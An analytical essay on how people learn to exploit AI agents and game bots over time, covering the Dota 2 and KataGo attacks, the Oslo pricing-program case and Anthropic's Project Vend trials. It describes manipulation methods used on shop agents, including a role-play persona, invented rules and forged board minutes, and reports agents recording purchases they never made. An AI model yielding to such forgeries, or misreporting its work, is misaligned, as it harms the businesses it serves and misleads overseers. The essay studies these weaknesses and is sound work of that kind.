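Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple scripts. In the prisoner's dilemma, one script defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. A person who made one early mistake would have had no way to repair the relationship. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round three.

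GPT-4 also had trouble taking turns. In a game called Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. People who play it repeatedly often alternate between the two. When GPT-4 played with a scripted player that alternated, it failed to match that player's choices, even though it could predict them. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

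Both remedies were short additions to the prompt, so these habits weren't fixed features of the model, and newer models may behave quite differently. The scripts also persisted longer than people would. The alternating script kept alternating no matter how often GPT-4 failed to match it, whereas a person might have given up or insisted on the same event every time.

Later studies have given people and models the same tasks. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compares them in single and repeated trust games, with some models told to be selfish or unselfish. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people and models including GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors and an inspection game against computer algorithms. The people believed that their opponent was a person.

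Giving people and models the same opponent makes it easier to compare how well they anticipate its moves. But it doesn't show what happens when a person changes tactics in response to a model and the model responds in turn. Telling participants that they face a person also removes a factor that decided whether extortion succeeded in the 500-round games. To measure how a language model and its users adapt to each other, experimenters would need people to knowingly play the model over many sessions.

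### Pay, length and sharing

Laboratory experimenters know exactly which rule a program follows, and they can assign people to programs at random. If people cooperate twice as often with one program as with another, the difference between the programs is almost certainly the cause. A shop that uses an AI agent lacks this control, because its customers bring different problems and may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the agent.

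The money at stake in these experiments is small. Dürsch and colleagues' laboratory players earned about €10 in half an hour, and Dezfouli and colleagues paid $0.40, plus a cent for each reward in the task with the squares. Even modest incentives can change behaviour, though. Dürsch and colleagues ran extra laboratory groups to find out why internet players, who competed only for a place on a public score table, produced more than laboratory players. People paid according to their profits produced 42.3 units on average, those paid a flat €10 produced 47.7, and unpaid volunteers produced 48.5, almost the same as the internet players' 48.7. Payment for results made people less aggressive, while playing at home instead of in the laboratory made little difference. These experiments don't show how people would act with hundreds of euros at stake, and refusing to cooperate with an extortioner is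 easier when it costs only a few cents.

When people knew that they faced a computer, extortion and generosity earned about the same over 60 rounds, and extortion earned more only in the 500-round games. A short experiment can miss an effect that takes time to develop. Even 500 rounds in a laboratory differ from a year of weekly purchases, in which people can think between purchases, forget what happened, or buy elsewhere.

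Participants also had to learn mostly on their own. Hilbe and colleagues seated them behind partitions and didn't let them talk during or after the game. Dürsch and colleagues' internet players could see each other's scores but not how anyone had achieved them. If the player who found the four-output cycle had posted it, everyone who later faced the best-response program could have averaged about 1,520 from the start. The average skill of isolated players is therefore weak evidence of how a program will fare once its customers share what they learn.

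The score table also led at least one internet player to hack the experiment's computer system and try to change the scores instead of trying to outwit the learning rule.

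## Public contests in which people search for weaknesses

In a public contest, thousands of people can attack the same system, try anything they like and tell each other what worked. The system usually stays fixed, so a weakness that one entrant finds early is still there for everyone else until the contest ends. Such searches are well documented in Dota 2 and Go, two games in which programs had already beaten some of the strongest human players.

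### A bot that beat professionals

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Small computer-controlled units called creeps march towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Some tournaments also include a one-on-one version, in which a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower.

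In August 2017 the AI company OpenAI brought a one-on-one bot to The International, the main championship of the video game Dota 2. The bot had learned mostly through self-play, training against copies of itself. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results that week against six current and former professionals, who won one of their 27 games against the newest version. Sumail, a top one-on-one player who lost all six of his games, called the bot unbeatable.

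The bot's one loss was to a player named Pajkatt, who had bought a healing item called a magic wand much earlier than usual. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against anyone with an early wand. OpenAI added this choice of items to the bot's training.

OpenAI also let visitors at the event play against the bot and try to beat it by any means. The post doesn't include how many of the more than 1,000 games they won, but it sorts the successful methods into three types.

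One method involved hardly any fighting with the bot. The player got the bot's creeps to give chase just as they appeared, and repeated this until dozens were following the player around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell. Other players bought two items, orb of venom and wind lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start of the game. This helped them get an early kill, after which they needed only one more to win. In the last method, which took a lot of skill, several very good players killed the bot right at the start by quickly landing three to five hits with an attack spell.

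The professionals had each played between two and ten games against the newest version. Together, the visitors had far more tries, and two of their three methods didn't depend on outplaying the bot in a fair fight. OpenAI expected to be able to fix all three the same way it had fixed the magic wand problem, but thought the full game, with five players a side, would need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

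### The OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, controlled all five heroes of a team. In a public match described by OpenAI (2018), it won a best-of-three series against very strong players but lost the third game, in which the audience picked heroes to put it at a disadvantage. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games.

OpenAI (2019) then announced the Arena, in which anyone could play against OpenAI Five for four days. One purpose was to find out how exploitable the bot was. Irpan (2019), writing just after the match against OG, expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, a trick that the bot would have trouble handling. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the bot's learning, so every team played against the same version.

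*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. The first human win came after 459 games, about six hours after the start, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

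One team won ten of the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost. GamesBeat and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) both give this number, and ONE Esports reports that the team won the ten games in a row with the same strategy. OpenAI Five was very good at large group fights, so the team avoided them by spreading out and attacking along separate paths. Its players killed enemy creeps before they could reach the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no creeps are nearby. They also made themselves invisible, attacked a building and ran away, which OpenAI Five handled badly. Finally, they bought items that do extra damage to buildings and quickly destroyed the main one, which the bot was slow to defend.

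### What the 99.4% is an average of

The average team played only 2.3 games, and 44% of all games were a team's first. Most teams therefore had little chance to learn how the bot behaved, and the 99.4% mainly describes how it did against newcomers.

People also abandoned many games. OpenAI Five never did, so Berner and colleagues counted each abandoned game as a win for it. These made up 3,140 of its 7,215 wins. Some people left as soon as they saw which heroes they would have to play with and against. Without the abandoned games, the bot lost 42 of 4,117 games, or 1.0% instead of 0.6%. Excluding them probably understates the bot's strength slightly, because people mostly abandoned games they were losing.

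Neither figure describes the bot's chances against the team that won ten times. If the report of that streak is right, the bot probably lost most of its games against this team's strategy. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would have a 0.01^10 chance of winning ten particular games in a row, or one in a hundred billion billion. With a 50% chance per game, the probability is still only about one in a thousand. A team needs a 93% chance per game to have an even chance of winning all ten.

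The team's full record is less certain because none of these reports gives its name or number of defeats. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. If this is their combined rate, the 29 teams played about 175 games. The other 28 teams won 32 games, so they played at least that many, which leaves at most about 143 for the team with ten wins. Its overall win rate would then be at least about 7%, even if it lost many games before it found the strategy.

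The 24% win rate is inflated because it includes only teams that won at least one game. A team that played twice and won once by luck counts as having a 50% win rate. But these teams also played about six games each, well over twice the average for all teams. Practice may have helped them win, or strong teams may have kept playing.

Players shared what they learned in Reddit threads and Discord servers devoted to finding the bot's weaknesses, according to ONE Esports. The bot still rarely lost. By WIN.gg's count, three teams had beaten it in the first 1,000 games, so it lost at most 39 of the remaining 6,257, or about 0.6%.

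The winning strategies were probably hard to carry out. GamesBeat reports that only 115 players beat the bot in competitive mode, and that 63% of them held Immortal rank, the game's highest. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written game bots. The results support him for those four days, but they are weaker evidence about what players would have found in a year, since one team took less than four days to find a strategy that won ten times.

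### Beating a Go program by playing badly

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. It looks ahead before each move, and it plays better when it examines more positions, called "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

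In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo by training other programs, called adversaries, to beat a frozen copy of it. The adversaries couldn't see KataGo's weights, but they could check which moves its network would favour in any position. Piche and colleagues later trained opponents against frozen language models in much the same way.

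Their first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary scattered stones through areas that KataGo effectively controlled. KataGo passed without removing them, the adversary passed too, and under the scoring rules for computer Go those areas didn't count for KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead.

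Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by not letting KataGo pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the modified program, and this one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This "cyclic" attack also worked on the original KataGo, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

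During these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary was a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A ranking of players by overall strength would therefore not reveal the weakness.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The expert then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server under normal playing conditions. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading programs.

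The human version seems to work better against other programs. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The human expert beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, probably because someone who understands the idea can adjust it to an opponent's replies.

Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Most used it to practice or analyze their games and weren't looking for ways to make it fail. Years of ordinary use can therefore leave a serious weakness undiscovered.

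### Defending KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games with KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, though in a slightly different way.

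*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One defence consisted of nine rounds in which a version of KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and an adversary then trained against the improved version. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a kind of neural network that can compare distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, so it might have trouble recognising a ring that spans much of the board.

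The table shows how often adversaries won. The figures for new adversaries come from games in which the defended program used 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | Existing adversaries | New adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

A developer who collects known attacks and reruns them after each update would get only the results in the first column, and all three defences would look successful.

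Most of the new adversaries had found other versions of the cyclic attack. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the versions about equally well, but training KataGo on some rings didn't teach it to recognise the rest. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't take a stone back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, although the trick worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

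The defences did make some attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained one more adversary, starting from an early version that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where the original adversary had won 97% against an undefended KataGo. Training the new adversary still took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

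### Patching known weaknesses

Developers often reply that such weaknesses don't matter much because they can be fixed once found. These cases partly support that view. The ban on early passing completely stopped the first attack on KataGo, and training on cyclic positions stopped the original cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding it.

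But the two fixes worked differently. The ban removed the move that the attack depended on, so no variation of it could succeed. Training on examples left every move available and only changed how KataGo judged positions similar to the examples, so an attacker could look for a ring that was different enough. A shop has a similar choice. If its payment system can't send a refund of more than $50 without an employee's approval, no message can get the agent to send more on its own. If the shop instead trains the agent on last month's manipulative messages, customers can try new wordings. A fixed limit doesn't help the agent tell whether a $30 claim is honest, though, and the ban didn't protect KataGo from attacks that used only ordinary moves.

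Patches also take time. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new adversaries, including the one that won by getting KataGo to give away stones. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which produced the 56% in the table. Each side responded to the other's latest version, and the attacker always responded last because the defended program stayed frozen during the attack.

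Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The main obstacle is finding the attacks, which in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while someone is attacking it. This would stop an attacker from practising on a fixed target, but a patient opponent might be able to influence what the program learns.

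OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition, so nobody found out whether a patch would have kept working. ONE Esports quotes Brockman as saying that further training could have taught the system to deal with invisibility, but wouldn't have changed the parts of its behaviour that programmers had written by hand. Berner and colleagues later trained a second version from scratch, which won more than 98% of its games against the first. This doesn't show that the second version would have beaten the team with ten wins, since KataGo was far stronger than the amateurs who could beat its adversary, yet still lost to that adversary.

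### Who takes part

People choose whether to enter a contest, and many enter because they enjoy breaking things or hope to win praise or money. Irpan expected every professional Dota team to play in the Arena, because beating the bot consistently would bring free publicity and a team that failed could keep quiet about it. When people decide what to report, successes are likely to be overrepresented. The Arena avoided this problem by recording every game.

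A contest can prove that a weakness exists, but it doesn't measure how many of a shop's customers will look for one. Nearly all entrants are attackers, while the share among customers may be tiny. Entrants who fail also lose little beyond their time, whereas a customer caught making false claims could lose an account. Both games were zero-sum, so entrants had no reason to preserve a good relationship with the bot, whereas a regular customer might.

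People have also attacked language-model agents in public contests. An attempt can be as short as one message, while a game of Dota 2 takes about 45 minutes, so one person can make many more attempts in the same time. This makes a success rate per attempt even harder to interpret without the number of attempts per person.

A large company can face many determined attackers even if they are a small share of its customers. If one customer in 10,000 put as much effort into beating a shop's agent as the Arena's best team put into beating OpenAI Five, a shop with a million customers would face a hundred such attackers. If any one of them published a method that worked, other customers could use it too.

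## Observations of AI agents dealing with real customers and traders

Customers and traders can also find an agent's weaknesses while doing ordinary business with it. Real money is at stake, and people can keep using a weakness for as long as it pays. One well-documented case predates today's language models and reached Norway's Supreme Court.

### Two day traders and a pricing program

In late 2007 and early 2008, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other, noticed the same pattern in a few rarely traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. The broker Timber Hill ran a program that offered to buy and sell these shares all day, to profit from the gap between its buying and selling prices. According to the court's judgment, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the program's flaw was that it moved both prices after each trade regardless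 of how many shares had changed hands.

The judgment divides the traders' method into three phases. Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101, and each trade moves both prices by 1 krone.

| Phase | The trader | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys 1,000 shares at 101 | 100 | 102 |
| 2 | Buys 10 shares five times, at 102, 103, 104, 105 and 106 | 105 | 107 |
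| 3 | Sells 1,000 shares at 105 | 104 | 106 |
| 3 | Sells the other 50 shares at 104 | 103 | 105 |

The trader pays 106,200 kroner in all and gets back 110,200, a gain of 4,000. The 50 extra shares cost 5,200 and sell for 5,200, so they serve only to raise the price of the first 1,000. Without them, the trader would have to sell the 1,000 shares at 100 and would lose 1,000 kroner. A program that moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares would also have been safe. The five small purchases would have raised its prices by 0.05 kroner in total, and the trader would have lost about 950 kroner on the 1,000 shares.

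The method also worked in reverse, when the traders made small sales to push the price down before buying back. They had to finish within a few minutes, before anyone else traded and disturbed the pattern. According to Information Age, Larsen told a newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" after a few trades against it. As in the laboratory cases of strategic teaching, the traders used small trades to change what the program would do next. But only the people were learning, since the program kept applying the same rule.

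Prosecutors charged one trader with doing this 42 times and the other 30 times, over a little more than four months. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, an average of about 5,800 and 5,200 kroner each time, although they sometimes lost money. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names the two men, who are called A and B in the published judgment.

An Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three to two. The judges agreed that the trades fitted the law's definition of manipulation, but the majority declined to punish the men, who had traded openly, given no false information and done the market little harm. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, added that a broker may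 reasonably accept some losses of this kind if a better program would cost more.

In his dissent, Judge Tønder pointed out that a human trader who priced shares like this would soon notice the losses and stop. The program couldn't, so the two men were able to go on for months. The weakness disappeared only when Timber Hill changed how the program adjusted its prices.

### An office shop run by Claude

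In March 2025 Anthropic put an AI agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's partner in the project was Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents can run businesses. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* dates Anthropic's chart of the results from 13 March to 17 April.

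Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop run by an AI agent called Claudius. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and it talked to customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's history was too long for the model to read at once. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

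The customers were Anthropic's own staff, who tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused requests for harmful substances, but people talked it into issuing discount codes, and it then let many others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Anthropic doesn't trace how the news spread, but others in Slack could easily learn of a concession made to one person.

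Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, so the discount was in effect a price cut for everybody. An item that cost the shop $3 and sold for $4 would earn nothing after the discount. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would do away with discount codes, but customers remembered what had worked, and within days it was offering the codes again.

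The shop lost money over the month. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes, which Claudius bought in large numbers and priced below cost. The craze for them began when an employee asked for one as a joke.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It got a system for keeping customer records, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could compare prices on suppliers' websites. It could also collect payment before placing an order. New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, whose job was to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. A third agent designed T-shirts and other merchandise.

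The shop did much better. It opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. After the chief executive arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

The supervising agent, which acted as chief executive, probably did little to make the business profitable. It turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2.50 and a refund costs it $10, so one extra refund cancels the saving from avoiding four discounts. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic found the checking procedures among the most useful changes and suspects that the business became profitable despite the supervising agent.

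Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up throughout, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The customers' behaviour also changed. Anthropic reports that its staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for the same name. Claudius accepted the claim and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

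The 80% figure therefore depends on both how readily the agents gave discounts and how hard people tried to get them. Anyone monitoring only the shop's discounts would have missed the attempts that targeted its gold prices and management.

### The Wall Street Journal trial

In November 2025 Anthropic let a newsroom try to break both versions. Joanna Stern described the three-week trial in the Wall Street Journal, and To Vima republished her account. The first version used the old model, Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while a handful of people were in the Slack channel, but then nearly 70 journalists joined.

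One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then made everything free, supposedly for a day. A colleague, Rob Barry, later cited a made-up company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, so it set all prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

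After a week, Anthropic brought in the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while the agents refused price cuts and special orders. Long then produced a document describing the business as a company whose purpose included fun for the newspaper's employees. She added forged board minutes recording the suspension of Seymour Cash's approval powers and a halt to all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

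Long's second attack targeted the new defence, a supervising agent that was stopping her from getting free goods. She invented a board that could overrule it. As with KataGo's defences, rerunning the old attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its record of conversations and instructions had become so long. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the test, said that this model had fewer safeguards than the models available to the public. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how easily people could fool an ordinary Claude product, though it shows how persistently some of them will try.

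A later agent resisted a similar forgery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose task was to buy supplies for a conference. One used Claude to forge a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff, and Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused to buy firearms and marijuana. This is encouraging, but the forgery was a single letter, while Long succeeded with hers after spending hours learning how Claudius reacted.

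### Exploits and unprompted mistakes

Many of the failures in these trials happened without a customer outwitting the agent. Claudius told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays Andon Labs' report that an agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

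| Trial | Weaknesses that people found and used | Mistakes the agent made unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office | Discounts on request, free items, a false claim about a vote | Invented a payment account, charged $3 for a drink that staff could get free from the next fridge |
| Wall Street Journal | An invented rule, forged board minutes | Told a customer that it had left cash beside the machine |
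| Fortune | None reported | Lost track of orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made |
| Stockholm café | None reported | Bought eggs and canned tomatoes it couldn't use |

An operator can estimate the rate of unprompted mistakes from a short trial with ordinary customers, because these mistakes don't depend on what the customers know. The same trial will usually underestimate the rate of successful exploits, which depends on customers' knowledge. Fixes for unprompted mistakes also last longer. Once Claudius had a tool that showed what it had paid for an item, it was less likely to sell below cost, and nobody was looking for a way around the tool. With exploits, customers can adapt to a fix, for example by writing a better forged document after the first one fails.

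Once people notice an agent's mistake, they can also exploit it. Claudius priced metal cubes below cost without anyone persuading it to, but such bargains give customers a reason to order more and to look for other mispriced items. Timber Hill's program had a similar flaw. It moved its prices too far after small trades, no matter who was trading, and two people worked out how to make a steady income from this.

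### Agents that bargain for people

In December 2025 Anthropic tested a market in which AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted offers and haggled in Slack, and the employees could not step in. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

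Anthropic also ran three copies of the market but didn't carry out the deals made in them. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two copies, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each gap is at least a fifth of the median price, which was $12. A few expensive goods raised the mean price to about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic warns that it may have somewhat overestimated the price gaps, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

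The owners didn't notice any of this. They rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference either.

Project Deal is good evidence that agents differ in skill, but it involved very little adaptation. It lasted a week, the participants were colleagues who volunteered, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market adversarial. Owners couldn't change an agent's instructions after a bad deal. The fairness ratings also suggest that some people would adapt slowly even in a longer market, because someone who doesn't know that a deal was poor has no reason to switch to another agent.

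Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a study of bargaining between consumers' agents and merchants' agents. Buyers with a weaker agent tended to pay about 2% more than when both agents were equally capable, and sellers with a weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. The two losses are closer in money than in percentage terms, because profit is only a small part of a price. If a shop buys an item for $86 and sells it for $98 instead of $100, the price is 2% lower but the profit falls by 14%, from $14 to $12.

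Measured as a share of the price, the gap between buyers was much larger in Project Deal. One likely reason is that retail goods have a list price, whereas nobody knows exactly what a broken bicycle is worth. The study's agents also overspent. In one example, the buyer hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to $900. An agent can overspend even if the seller hasn't noticed a weakness, but a seller who had seen it happen a few times would have little reason to offer a lower price.

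### Five months of an AI-run shop

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where customers and employees can deal with the same agent for months. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes the agent, Luna, as in effect the chief executive, who decides what to sell and at what price. Luna had a budget of $100,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

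According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna took in about $20,000 in its first five months and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left. Revenue therefore averaged about $130 a day. Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

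The published figures can't be complete. If the budget fell by almost $40,000 while the shop took in $20,000, it spent almost $60,000. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and etailment puts the cost of the AI model at another $20,000. Together these come to $57,500, which leaves less than $2,500 for stock and wages. Andon Labs is probably paying some costs separately, so the actual loss is likely to be larger.

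Luna made unprompted mistakes here too, such as charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Customers showed little sign of learning to exploit it, perhaps because there were so few. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGate report whose headline finding was that the shop had no customers. If shoppers stay away because the prices are too high, the shop's records won't show the reason.

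Luna's employees deal with it every working day, so they have had more chance to learn its habits. etailment reports that Luna gave no warning for 27 late arrivals and was generous with time off. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting a policy it had written. Staff may have learned that lateness had no consequences, or this worker may have had trouble arriving on time under any manager. Attendance records from before and after the first unpunished late arrival would help to distinguish these explanations, especially alongside records from a similar shop with a human manager.

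Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, approves of Luna's kindness to its staff. He also mentions tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. A shop that switched to a more ruthless model might lose the extra profit once its employees and customers adjusted.

### Control groups and uneventful sales

Field cases can prove that a weakness exists outside the laboratory and that people will exploit it for money or for fun. They also show how long a weakness can last. Timber Hill's lasted more than four months. They rarely show why an agent's results improved or worsened, because usually only one version of the agent is running.

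An operator with several branches could make a better comparison by keeping the old agent in some branches while running the new one in others. The branches would need separate customers. If all the customers used one Slack channel, a trick discovered at one machine would reach the others within minutes, and the comparison would understate the difference between the agents. Project Deal used random assignment, but the agents' owners couldn't react during the market. Testing adaptation would require both random assignment and enough time for people to respond.

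Reports also leave out most of the uneventful dealings. Stern reported the live fish, but not how many people bought a drink at the normal price. Anthropic's figures for Seymour Cash are more useful because they include both approvals and refusals. Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused, or nearly 90%. But the figures don't show how many of the customers who asked were trying to cheat and how many had a fair complaint.

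The Norwegian judgment has a similar gap. It covers 72 occasions on which two men traded against the program, but not the ordinary trades on which the program earned its margin. In the example with prices of 99 and 101 kroner, the program earns 2 kroner on each share it buys and resells, so ordinary trading in 2,000 shares would make up for one loss of 4,000 kroner. Without knowing how many shares it traded, nobody can say whether the program was a good investment despite its flaw.

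Operators have most of the missing information, but they may prefer to publicise success. Petersson told Fortune that, after a year, he didn't think humans could do much better than his company's vending machine agent, but the article gives no sales or profit figures to support this. An agent's account of its own work is even weaker evidence. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna answers a request for decision logs by describing dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. Vendo's notes at Fortune listed items as bought when they weren't. Payment records and stock counts would be more reliable, particularly if they distinguished first-time customers from people who had dealt with the agent before.

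## Tests with fixed or simulated counterparts

Testing an agent by having it run a real shop for months is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with fixed scoring. In some benchmarks the agent works alone. In others a language model plays the customer, or several agents compete in a simulated market. How much we can infer from a good score about an agent's dealings with people who learn depends on how much the other side in the test can react.

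### Tasks with nobody on the other side

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of progress called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

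Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people time h. The 80% horizon is roughly a fifth as long. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so it should succeed about 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks. The curve is symmetric, so its success rate should fall to about 20% on tasks of just over nine hours.

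The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They took people from one second to 30 hours, and a program scored every answer. Kwa and colleagues point out that no task involves dealing with other autonomous agents, and that the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. The nearest exceptions are five tasks in which the agent writes code that has to withstand an adversary. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites these gaps to argue that the tasks are unrealistic.

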